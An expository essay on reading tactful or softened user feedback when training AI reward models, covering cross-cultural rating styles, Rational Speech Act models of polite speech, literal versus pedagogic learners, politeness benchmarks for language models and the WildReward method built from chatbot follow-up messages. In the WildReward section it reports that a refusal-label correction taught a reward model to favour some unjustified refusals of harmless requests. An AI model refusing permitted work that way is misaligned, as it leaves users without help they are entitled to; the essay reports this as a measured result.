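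Developers already collect feedback on AI across many countries. In PRISM (2024), a dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from 21 language models from 1 to 100. Participants had their own conversations, so a low average in one country might reflect harder topics or worse answers as well as stricter marking. But each person scored several responses to the same prompt, and comparing those scores removes any generosity the person applied equally to all of them. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, has people in five countries choose between responses, which avoids most differences in how people use rating scales. No published study appears to have measured how much of the difference between countries' ratings of AI comes from response style or tact, so the survey results above only suggest what might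 happen.

### Correcting by nationality

A developer who makes no correction still affects whose wishes count, as the speeches show. Nationality is also easy to use, because a new user's country is often available before she has given any feedback, when the system has no other information about her. If habits differ between countries, even a rough adjustment might be better than treating her as the average user.

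A national average describes most individuals poorly. Smith and colleagues divided their participants into 55 cultural groups and found that 25% to 28% of the variation in response styles lay between groups and the rest within them. Suppose response styles follow a bell curve, a quarter of the variation lies between groups, and the developer knows each group's average exactly. In a group whose average is one standard deviation above the mean of all group averages, subtracting the group's excess would move about 61% of members closer to the truth and 39% further away.

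People who share a language can also treat an assistant very differently. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined 30 conversations between native English speakers and a seemingly automated cooking assistant that a person secretly operated. Sixteen users were terse and often typed little more than "next". Seven were polite and appreciative, and six asked many questions but used fewer courtesies. One thanked and praised the assistant throughout and apologised to it. The study did not measure criticism, but a politeness correction for English speakers would have to cover a wide range of manners.

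Choosing which group to correct for is also hard. Harzing found that Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays, and that their answers generally fell between those of Malays and those of respondents in China and Hong Kong. In the United States, *Differences in the Survey Responses* found that Asian American science and engineering students chose the middle of a five-point scale more often than White students did. A correction based on nationality would treat the two groups in each country as the same, while one based on ancestry would require sensitive information about every user. Rating habits also vary with the situation. The auto-rickshaw drivers in Bangalore changed their answers when a foreign interviewer had a stake in what they said, and a fixed correction for India would have missed that change.

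More seriously, the correction can remove a real complaint. Suppose an assistant writes clumsy Japanese, and Japanese users rate it a point lower than Americans do. A developer who attributes the gap to strict Japanese raters will add the point back, and the assistant will not learn to write better Japanese. The developer cannot tell from the assistant's ratings alone whether the raters are strict or the Japanese is poor. To find out, the developer would need people in both countries to rate something of the same known quality, such as anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions that everyone scores. Smith and colleagues warn of the same problem in surveys, where adjusting for response style can remove genuine differences between cultures.

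Adjusting for culture also raises a fairness objection. Two users could type the same "good" about the same speech, and the system would give one user's praise less weight because of where she comes from. If she meant what she typed, she has no obvious way to have it counted in full.

On this evidence, it would be more reasonable for a developer to use a country's average as a weak first guess, and let each user's own feedback replace it, than to apply a fixed correction by nationality. If a user from a supposedly tactful country calls her first draft "horrible" and her second "good", her earlier bluntness is already some reason to believe the "good".

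## Inferring the opinion and the tact together

A listener who hears "not bad" has to infer both what the speaker thinks of the work and how much she wants to be kind about it. Each inference depends on the other. If he knew she was blunt, he could take her words literally, and if he knew she hated the work, he could tell that she was being tactful. Yoon and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical model within the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models in which speakers choose words by imagining a listener and listeners interpret words by imagining a speaker.

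### Building the model from the bottom up

The model starts with a literal listener, $L_0$, who hears the words $w$ and updates his beliefs about the quality of the work, $s$:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid w) \propto \mathcal{L}(w, s)\,P(s)$$

$\mathcal{L}(w, s)$ is how well the words suit work of quality $s$, and $P(s)$ is how likely that quality seemed beforehand.

Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach*, adapted an early version of the model to German. They asked 32 German speakers whether each of five words matched the opinion of someone who had rated a cake, or a similar effort, from one to five hearts. Everyone accepted "gut" (good) for four hearts, 90% accepted it for five, 66% for three, and 3% each for two and one. If all five ratings are equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "gut" finds the probability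 of each rating by dividing its share by the sum of all five. Four hearts then has a 38% probability, and the average expected rating is 4.03 hearts.

Next comes a speaker, $S_1$, who knows the true quality and imagines how this literal listener will react. She scores each possible remark by

$$U_1(w; s, \phi) = \phi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid w) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s' \mid w)}[V(s')] - C(w)$$

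The first term rewards informing and is highest when the words would make the listener confident of the true quality. The second rewards kindness. It is the average value, $V$, of the quality the listener would infer, and in the simplest version $V$ is the number of hearts. The weight $\phi$ ranges from 0 (the speaker only wants to be kind) to 1 (the speaker only wants to inform). $C(w)$ penalizes longer remarks.

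The table applies this to a speaker who thinks a cake deserves two hearts and weighs the two goals equally. It uses the German figures and leaves out the cost, because every option is a single word. Lumer and Buschmeier did not make this calculation.

| Word | Informing term | Kindness term | Score at $\phi$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| großartig (amazing) | −3.73 | 4.70 | 0.49 |
| gut (good) | −4.47 | 4.03 | −0.22 |
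| okay | −1.71 | 3.39 | 0.84 |
| schlecht (bad) | −0.97 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| schrecklich (terrible) | −1.47 | 1.23 | −0.12 |

A speaker who only wants to inform picks "schlecht", and one who only wants to be kind picks "großartig". With equal weights, the best choice is "okay". People don't always pick the best option, so the model turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_{S_1}(w \mid s, \phi) \propto e^{\alpha U_1(w; s, \phi)}$$

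The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the speaker chooses the highest-scoring word. At $\alpha$ = 3, she would say "okay" about 62% of the time.

The tact-aware reader is the listener who reasons about this speaker. He knows neither the quality nor her weight on informing, so he infers both:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid w) \propto P_{S_1}(w \mid s, \phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

For every combination of quality and weight, the listener estimates how likely such a speaker would be to use these words, then multiplies that by how plausible the combination was beforehand. "Your poem was terrible" is easy to interpret, because a kind speaker would hardly ever say it. "Your poem was amazing" could come from an honest admirer or from someone so kind that her praise reveals nothing about the poem. "Not bad" is ambiguous in the same way.

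Finally, Yoon and colleagues added a speaker who thinks about this more perceptive listener and cares what he will conclude about her:

$$U_2 = \omega_{\text{inf}} \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid w) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s' \mid w)}[V(s')] + \omega_{\text{pres}} \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid w) - C(w)$$

The first two terms are the earlier goals of informing and being kind. The third is self-presentation. The speaker wants to be known for a particular mixture of honesty and kindness, and this term is high when her remark leads the listener to infer that mixture. She chooses among remarks by the same probability rule as before.

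This last goal explains why anyone would say "it wasn't terrible" about a terrible poem. The remark is less informative than "terrible" and less kind than "amazing", so a speaker who wanted only to inform or only to be kind would have little reason to say it. But it makes a speaker look like she cares about both. It also conveys a lower opinion than its literal meaning does, because the listener suspects that she chose it out of kindness. She expects the listener to discount the remark, so a reader who takes it literally will get a better impression of the poem than she meant to give.

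The same term can make people sound harsher than they feel. In the model, a speaker who wants to look informative says more negative things than one who is just being informative, because only a plainly negative remark rules out kindness as the motive. A paid rater who wants to seem rigorous might behave this way, and a correction that always adjusts feedback downward would then increase the error.

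### Testing the model on speakers

Yoon and colleagues tested the last speaker in an online experiment with 202 people in the United States. Each participant read 12 short scenarios, such as one in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. The scenario gave Ann's private opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to make Bob feel good, give him accurate feedback, or do both. The 12 scenarios covered every combination of opinion and goal. Participants chose what Ann would say from two menus, one with "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other with "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing", which gave eight possible phrases. A separate group of 51 people had judged the phrases' literal meanings.

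When the work was bad, participants chose negated phrases such as "it wasn't terrible" for Ann more often if she wanted to be both kind and informative than if she had only one of those goals. The difference was large when compared with wanting only to be informative, and smaller but still clear when compared with wanting only to be kind.

The full model explained 97% of the variance in participants' choices. That figure slightly overstates how good the model is, because people almost never chose some phrases in some situations, and any sensible model would predict this. The team therefore compared versions of the model using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. Bayes factors penalise flexibility, because a model that could fit anything assigns little probability to any particular result.

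| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, be kind, look good | 0.97 | – |
| Inform, look good | 0.96 | −11.1 |
| Inform, be kind | 0.92 | −25.1 |
| Inform | 0.83 | −274.9 |
| Be kind, look good | 0.23 | −864.0 |
| Look good | 0.23 | −873.8 |
| Be kind | 0.22 | −885.5 |

A log Bayes factor of −11.1 means that the data were roughly 69,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next-best model. The two models differ by only one point in variance explained, but the difference lies in the cases that matter most for reward inference. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved no hearts and Ann wanted to be both kind and honest.

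An earlier version shows how a high fit can hide such a failure. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with five quality levels and ten phrases, in which the model explained 96% of the variance. Yet the model predicted almost no difference in negation between the speaker with both goals and the speaker who only wanted to be kind, one of the contrasts the experiment was meant to test. The 2020 team revised the model over several rounds, then registered their predictions and analysis before collecting the final data, so they could not have tuned it to those results.

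When Ann's only stated goal was accurate feedback, the model's best-fitting weights were 0.36 on informing, 0.02 on kindness and 0.62 on self-presentation. If real critics are similar, telling people to be accurate will make them give less weight to kindness but won't stop them from managing how they look. These estimates depend on the model being right. Participants were also predicting what a fictional woman would say to a fictional poet, so the experiment measures what they believe about tact, and they might be blunter or kinder to a real poet themselves.

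### One half of the problem at a time

The listener matters more than the speaker for reward inference, and the main evidence about listeners is older. *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) tested inferences about opinions and goals in separate experiments. In one, 35 people learned what Bob had said about Ann's cake and whether he wanted to be honest, nice or mean, then guessed how many hearts he privately gave it. In the other, 45 people learned what he had said and how many hearts he gave it, then judged how likely he was to have each goal.

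Participants made sensible guesses about both quality and Bob's goals. They discounted praise from a Bob who wanted to be nice, and discounted "amazing" more than "okay". They did not discount criticism, and took "bad" to mean the same from a nice Bob as from an honest one. The model explained 97% of the variance in average guesses about quality for the honest and nice Bobs, and 82% of the variance in judgements about his goals. It did worse when Bob wanted to be mean, because participants took "amazing" from a mean Bob as sarcasm, which the model could not represent.

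*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) likewise describes the model as inferring either the speaker's goals from the words and the quality, or the quality from the words and the goals. A system that reads a user's comment has only the words, and neither of the 2016 experiments tested people who had only the words.

### What "not bad" is worth

A small invented example shows what happens when both are unknown. Suppose that retirement speeches are either poor or good, equally often, and that people say "not bad" at these rates:

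| Speaker's opinion | Blunt speakers | Tactful speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 15% | 60% |
| Good | 20% | 10% |

Tactful people mostly use the phrase to cover for poor work and have warmer words for good work. Blunt people use it slightly more for good work. If a share $t$ of speakers is tactful, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{poor} \mid \text{“not bad”}) = \frac{0.15(1-t) + 0.60t}{0.35 + 0.35t}$$

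If everyone is blunt, a speech described as "not bad" has a 43% chance of being poor. That chance rises to 71% if half the speakers are tactful and to 86% if all of them are. "Not bad" can therefore be weak evidence for the speech or strong evidence against it, depending on how many speakers are tactful. A language model labelled 6% of conversations with Claude polite or deferential. If the same share of speakers were tactful, the chance would be 48%, and "not bad" would be almost no evidence either way.

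When half the speakers are tactful, the listener can also assign a probability to each of the four kinds of speaker. After hearing "not bad", he should give a 57% probability to a tactful speaker who thinks the speech is poor, 19% to a blunt one who thinks it is good, 14% to a blunt one who thinks it is poor, and 10% to a tactful one who thinks it is good. If only a quarter of speakers were tactful, the first two would be equally likely, and the listener could not tell them apart.

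Collecting more comments does not solve this by itself. Imagine two raters who each read 100 speeches and write "good" about 60 of them and "not bad" about the other 40. One is blunt, and the 40 struck her as decent. The other is tactful, and the 40 struck her as poor. Their records are identical, and they would still be identical after 10,000 speeches. In general, a record of text reveals only how often a rater uses each phrase:

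$$P(w) = \sum_s P(w \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The right-hand side combines her habits, $P(w \mid s)$, with her opinions, $P(s)$. Many different pairs produce the same total, and the text gives no basis for choosing between them. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It would also arise in the teaching game if a teacher always sounded happier than she was.

A long record would help a developer who already knew each type of rater's habits, because tactful and blunt people would usually use different mixtures of phrases. But to learn those habits, the developer needs remarks from people whose opinions are known in some other way, such as through anchor items, which are pieces of work of known quality. If both raters read a speech that each was known to find poor, the blunt one would write "bad" and the tactful one "not bad", and their records would no longer match.

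Without such information, the system has to assume a value for $t$. Yoon and colleagues made an equivalent assumption by treating every weight on kindness as equally likely beforehand. They called this a simplification and expected the true pattern to vary with culture and context. The assumption does little harm in a model of how people talk, but in reward inference it can determine whether "not bad" raises or lowers the score of a speech.

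### Using the relationship as a clue

People often know whom a speaker is talking to but rarely know her goals. Lumer and Buschmeier therefore told participants about the speaker's relationship to the person she was addressing instead of her goal. Their 84 German-speaking participants read that a woman had described another woman's cake, or a similar effort, with one of the five words, and guessed how many hearts she really gave it. She was speaking to a close friend, an easy-going boss, a distant colleague or a dreaded boss. The second column below gives the ratings a literal listener would expect, calculated from the earlier figures, and the columns after it give participants' average guesses.

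| Word | Literal listener | Said to a close friend | Easy-going boss | Distant colleague | Dreaded boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| großartig | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.46 | 4.31 | 3.69 |
| gut | 4.03 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| okay | 3.39 | 2.38 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| schlecht | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| schrecklich | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.11 |

Tact may explain only part of the gap between the literal listener and the friend, because "okay" also suggests a low opinion: someone who liked the cake would have said "gut". Comparing the friend with the dreaded boss better isolates the effect of the relationship. The two differ by 0.7 hearts for "okay" and "gut" and by 1.1 for "großartig", but hardly at all for the two negative words, which participants believed whoever the listener was. A tact-aware reader modelled on these participants would adjust praise and take open criticism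 at face value.

The same participants also predicted how indirectly the speaker would answer, on a scale from 0 (very direct) to 100 (very indirect). For a cake she gave five hearts, the median predictions ranged from 0 with a close friend to 13 with a dreaded boss. For a one-heart cake, they were 34.5 with the friend, 69.5 with the easy-going boss, 85 with the distant colleague and 98.5 with the dreaded boss. So people expect more softening as the opinion gets worse, which compresses the bottom of a reward scale. They also expected more softening with the distant colleague than with the easy-going boss. This suggests that distance matters at least as much as power, although "easy-going" and "dreaded" also describe how likeable the boss is.

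The model reproduced the guesses fairly well for three of the relationships, with $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.79. For the dreaded boss, $R^2$ was −0.2, which is worse than predicting the average guess every time. Participants disagreed more about what people tell a dreaded boss, so there was less of a pattern to capture. This is a serious weakness for correcting feedback given under authority, such as a driver's rating of the app that assigns her jobs, because the model failed where the correction would be largest.

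The team also compared two explanations of the relationship's effect: either speakers facing a boss put less weight on informing, or that weight stayed the same and good news became more valuable. Both explanations fitted the data equally well overall, so the team could not tell which was right. Because the cakes and speakers were fictional, the guesses can be used to study how people interpret tact, but not how often they interpret it correctly.

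### Doubts about the model

The speaker in these experiments always chooses from a short list, which makes the calculation possible because the probability of a remark depends on what else she could have said. Real critics can say anything. Yoon and colleagues mention replies such as "It's hard to write a good poem", which is unlike any of their eight phrases. The list also doesn't cover a user who asks for a story from Marta's first year, praises only the opening joke, or says nothing. Extending the model to these responses would require estimating how often people with each opinion give them.

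Participants in the main experiments were Americans recruited online, and they were told what the speaker wanted. Ordinary feedback comes without this information, and a person's goals may change from one sentence to the next. Testing the model in German was a useful step, but most of those participants were students.

Terkourafi (2023), in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research*, raises a more basic objection. The model assumes that politeness always takes extra thought, because the speaker has to work out what the listener will think of her. Terkourafi argues that much of it is habit, and that people say what they usually say in a given situation and listeners find it polite because they expected it. She also objects to judging how much effort a phrase takes by its length, since a long phrase that everybody uses may take less effort than a short one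 that the speaker has to invent. As evidence that people can skip elaborate reasoning about each other's intentions, she cites a reading experiment in which irony regularly followed bad events. Socially inclined participants learned the pattern and began to recognise the irony faster, apparently without working out each character's intentions afresh.

If Terkourafi is right, the damage to reward inference is limited. The calculation for "not bad" uses only how often people say it about poor and good work, and those rates are equally useful whether people choose the phrase strategically or by reflex. The damage comes when a developer uses the model to predict unmeasured rates. A model based on goals might predict that a user will soften her remarks when talking to a boss instead of a friend, while a user speaking from habit would say "not bad" to both.

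Tact can also be hard to distinguish from the meaning of a word. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025), Machino, Hofer and colleagues asked 49 British and American participants to interpret remarks such as "You've been very helpful", with five modifiers from "slightly" to "extremely". "Quite" weakened negative words such as "boring" more for the British than for the Americans. This difference remained in a second experiment, where a narrator described the situation and there was no listener to be polite to, so it probably reflects what "quite" means to each group.

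When Machino and colleagues fitted a version of the model to these interpretations, removing the kindness term made almost no difference. They suspect that their measure of kindness, a separate group's ratings of how polite each remark was, also captured other things such as sarcasm or exaggeration. They also treated each country as having one set of manners. Other analyses in the same study found that politeness ratings helped to predict interpretations, so the result doesn't show that listeners ignore tact. It does show that a model can describe how people read feedback even when its tact component contributes almost nothing. A developer who adds such a component should check whether removing it makes the inferred opinions any worse.

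Researchers have since built several other models on the same trade-off, as *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes. In *How to handle the truth*, Carcassi and Franke (2023) separate two decisions that the original model combines. Their speaker first decides what to convey, which may stretch the truth, and then chooses words that convey it. If people do work this way, some tact can't be detected from the wording. A woman who thinks a speech deserves three out of ten but decides to convey a five will use the same words as someone who honestly gives it a five. Hedges or faint praise would not distinguish the two, so the listener would need to know how far she tends to stretch the truth.

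*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits the same equations to language models' answers in a polite-speech task and estimates how heavily each model weighs informing, kindness and self-presentation. This could help developers who test reward learning on users simulated by language models. If the simulated users weigh these goals very differently from people, a correction that works on them may fail on real feedback.

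### When a literal reader is the safer mistake

Since nobody can be sure how tactful a given user is, a developer has to consider which error would do less harm. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar choice for robots that learn from demonstrations. A literal person does what is best for her, whereas a pedagogic person acts to teach the robot what she wants. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether it may cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic one always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

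Now suppose she takes the pavement. With no prior leaning either way, a robot that assumes she is literal puts the chance that grass is forbidden at 67%, while a robot that assumes she is teaching is certain of it. If she was only strolling, the second robot's conclusion is far too strong. A reader who treats every missing compliment as a coded complaint makes a similar mistake.

Milli and Dragan proved that the literal robot makes the safer mistake whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. Write $u_{pr}$ for how well person $p$ and robot $r$ do together, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic, so that $u_{10}$ is the result for a pedagogic person with a literal robot. Then

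$$u_{11} \ge u_{10} \ge u_{00} \ge u_{01}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

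This proof does not apply to tact, because the second step fails. Teaching makes a person's behaviour easier for a literal robot to interpret, but softening makes her words harder for a literal reader to interpret. Without that step, either mistake can be worse. In the "not bad" example, a literal reader would guess that the speech was good, and would be wrong 86% of the times he heard the phrase if every speaker were tactful. A reader who assumed that everyone was tactful would guess that the speech was poor, and would be wrong 57% of the time if every speaker were blunt.

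Their experimental results give a broader reason for caution. They used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Half the participants played only for their own score. The rest knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The robot had to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and penalised colours was true.

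As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real people evidently departed from the model in ways that hurt the robot that relied on it.

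Part of the reason was that people varied. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan had not identified. A tact-aware reader faces the same danger, since it makes detailed assumptions about people who vary at least as much. For ordinary chatbot users, who mostly seem to speak plainly, taking explicit verdicts literally may well be the safer mistake. Literal reading is harder to defend when employees are commenting on a speech by a director they fear.

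Milli and Dragan also tried giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted what people did much better, yet the robot's inferences did not improve. They explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, which works just as well for feedback. Suppose nine speeches receive these remarks:

| | "Great" | "Not bad" | "Bad" |
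|---|---|---|---|
| Good speeches | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor speeches | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models agree about how people describe good speeches, but one correctly assumes that people call a third of poor speeches "not bad", while the other wrongly assumes two-thirds. The correct model makes the nine remarks four times as probable as the wrong one does. But if both models also assume that good and poor speeches are equally common, the correct one gives "not bad" a 50% chance of meaning a poor speech, and the wrong one gives it 67%. The wrong model's figure matches the table, where two of the three speeches called "not bad" were poor, because its error about wording happens to cancel its error about how common poor speeches are. If the correct model also took into account that six of the nine speeches were poor, it would give 67% too.

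## Using language models to read feedback in conversation logs

The hand-built tact-aware reader uses a short list of remarks and an estimate of how often people make each one about good and bad work. A language model can read any remark, along with the request and the draft it refers to. It could detect that the user asked for a speech about Marta, got one that could be about anybody, and complained only about the ending. Developers already use language models to label users' messages as satisfied or dissatisfied, and train other models on the labels.

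A language model's interpretation of feedback, like the hand-built reader's, depends on an assumption about how common tactful users are. The model picks up this assumption during training, but nobody chose it or checked it against users' private opinions.

### Tests with indirect remarks

Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tested 34 language models on dialogue from a Chinese television drama about an emperor's court. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on conceiving within days, though everyone present knows the emperor has scarcely visited her. The compliment hints that the child isn't his. The models had to identify what the speaker meant, what a particular listener concluded, how each listener reacted, and whether the remark was genuinely polite, falsely polite or openly rude. The researchers took the correct answers from 47 hours of expert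 commentary on the series.

| Score (%) | Speaker's intention | Listener's conclusion | Kind of politeness | Listeners' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 59.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 50.4 | 63.2 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 28.3 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 | – |

GPT-6 Astra misidentified the kind of politeness about one time in ten, and GPT-5 about four times in ten. GPT-4o-mini did barely better than chance on the first two tasks. This matters because two of the log studies discussed below used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to label feedback.

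Some models may have relied partly on prior knowledge of the series. When the team changed the characters' names, the accuracy of another strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. Adding a textbook definition of mock politeness to the instructions also lowered the accuracy of all three models the team tried it on, by 5 to 16 percentage points. A developer who tells a labelling model that users are often tactful should therefore check whether this makes the labels worse.

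Softened criticism in ordinary feedback could be harder to detect than the insults in the drama, because a hostile speaker often wants someone to notice an insult, while a kind critic may be trying to hide her opinion.

Language models can miss an implied negative meaning or infer one that isn't there. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. When a Hindi speaker answered an invitation with "Let's see, I'll try", models predicted that she would come, although native speakers recognise this as a polite refusal. When an older Punjabi relative told a younger one "you look quite thin", a conventional way to show care, all five models took it as mockery. A model that made both kinds of mistake with feedback would miss some tactful complaints and treat some harmless remarks as complaints.

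*ADAB* (2026) reports that 48% of language models' errors on Arabic text were labelling polite text as neutral, and that 11.3% were confusing polite with impolite. The models often took implied criticism literally. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts who reviewed a model's explanations of politeness trusted it on explicit signs such as "thank you" and "please", but thought it overrated hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", which do not always signal politeness. A model that overrates hedges when reading feedback would mistake sincere doubt for tact.

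None of these tests compared a model's guess with a critic's private rating, so they do not provide an error rate for softened criticism.

### Writing tactfully and reading tact

Language models can write tactful criticism. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins gave models the scenarios from Yoon and colleagues' experiment, including the speaker's private opinion and her goal. When the models chose from the original eight phrases, the correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then asked 156 people and three of the larger models to write their own replies. Human judges preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons.

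People hedged less when they liked the work, but Zhao and Hawkins found that the models kept using hedges and indirect wording even in praise. For poor work, the models often paired a compliment with a suggestion. The negations that Yoon and colleagues studied, such as "wasn't terrible", were rare in free writing, appearing in 35 of the 527 replies that judged the work with an adjective.

In this experiment, the models knew the speaker's opinion and goal and had to find suitable words. Reading feedback is a different task because the reader has to infer the opinion from the words. The models' writing habits could also mislead developers who use them to simulate users. If simulated users hedge when they like something, hedges will look more harmless than they are in people's feedback.

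### From follow-up messages to a reward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward from ordinary conversations without asking anyone for a rating. They used the English and Chinese conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sort 10,000 follow-up messages by what each implied about the previous answer. It labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

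The team then built its training data in five steps.

1. **Label the follow-up messages.** The same model assigned each message to one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. Its instructions told it to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong.
2. **Recover implicit praise.** If a neutral message closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it, the team relabelled the neutral message as positive. This added about 12,310 cases.
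3. **Check complaints about refusals.** Users often object when an assistant refuses a harmful request. The labelling model looked for complaints about justified refusals, and the team corrected about 572 labels.
4. **Drop the remaining neutral messages.** This left about 186,000 cases, each with a conversation, a request, an answer and a label from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).
5. **Train by ordinal regression.** This method learns the order of the labels without assuming that they are evenly spaced.

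For each answer $x$, the trained model estimates the probability that the label $y$ would be above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, which is the average label under the model's predicted probabilities. Taking this average reintroduces even spacing between the labels, so moving from rejection to correction raises the reward by one point, the same as moving from polite engagement to explicit satisfaction.

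The processing greatly increased the share of positive messages. In the first sample, about 6% of the non-neutral messages were positive. Peng and colleagues report that step 2 enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies a final total of about 55,000 positive cases, or 29% of the training data. Most of the approval in the training data therefore seems to come from the looser definition of a positive message in step 1 and the relabelling in step 2, rather than from users who plainly said they were satisfied.

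WildReward did well on several standard tests in which a reward model picks the better of two or more answers. Its larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can be misled by features such as length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. WildReward also led on a test of factual correctness (65.6% against 64.4%). It scored lower on a test of people's preferences (62.5% against 64.6%) and on the older RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%).

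The team also used the reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. So ordinary conversations contain useful information about quality, even when a model labels them imperfectly. But no test measured whether users had softened their opinions.

The 572 corrected refusal labels made up only 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. When the team trained the smaller version without the refusal check, its accuracy on harmful requests, where refusing is correct, fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a normal answer, rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The correction taught the model to prefer justified refusals, but also some unjustified ones.

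A few hundred labels can probably matter this much because refusals resemble each other, so the labels all push the reward in the same direction. Tact could have a similar effect if it were concentrated in one kind of task. For example, if people thanked an assistant for every condolence letter, however clumsy, a small number of false positives might distort the reward for condolence letters while leaving overall benchmark scores almost unchanged.

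### Counting courtesy as satisfaction

WildReward's instructions define positive engagement as clear positive emotion together with a meaningful extension of the answer. One example is "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" The rule makes sense for someone exploring an idea, but a tactful critic phrases complaints the same way. The table shows how the instructions would probably apply to the retirement speech.

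| User's message | Probable label | Training score |
|---|---|---|
| "This isn't what I asked for." | Explicit rejection | 1 |
| "You forgot to mention her years in Leeds." | Error correction | 2 |
| "Could you add a story from her first year?" | Neutral or unclear | Usually dropped |
| "Great opening! Could you add a story from her first year?" | Positive engagement | 3 |
| "Thanks!" | Explicit satisfaction | 4 |

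The third and fourth messages ask for the same repair, but adding a compliment turns a message that WildReward would usually discard into evidence that the speech was good. The last user's thanks earn the highest score whatever she thinks of the speech, as they would with a keyword reward.

The instructions warn that dissatisfied users often ask follow-up questions, and they tell the labelling model not to infer satisfaction just because the user stays on the topic. But they don't warn that a dissatisfied user may begin with a compliment.

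Step 2 can spread the error to nearby messages. Suppose a user praises the opening joke and then asks two neutral questions about the same speech. If the questions are worded similarly enough to the praise, they are counted as positive too. The team checked 20 such cases and agreed with the assumption in 90% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The team also judged the cases by reading the conversations, which doesn't reveal what the users privately thought.

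A fallback rule causes a different problem. If a user's message is unclear, the instructions let the labelling model judge the assistant's answer and label the message as positive engagement if the answer is good or rejection if it is poor. These labels record the model's assessment of the answer instead of the user's. A language model might well rate a fluent retirement speech highly even if it could be about anybody, and the user's ambiguous "okay" would then be labelled as positive engagement.

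Few chatbot users seem to be very polite, which limits how much politeness can distort the reward. But polite users may supply a disproportionate share of the positive labels, because satisfied blunt users often just type their next request, and WildReward discards most of those messages. The evidence of approval could therefore come mainly from polite users, whose approval is hardest to interpret.

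### Learning from complaints instead of praise

Three other studies use WildChat but report different amounts of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages. It labelled 26.5% of them as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise, or 36% and 1.7% of follow-up messages when opening requests are excluded. The 36% is about twice the 17% that Peng and colleagues classed as negative, mainly because it includes users who refined or clarified a request without criticising the answer. Whether "Could you add a story from her first year?" counts as a complaint depends on the labelling instructions.

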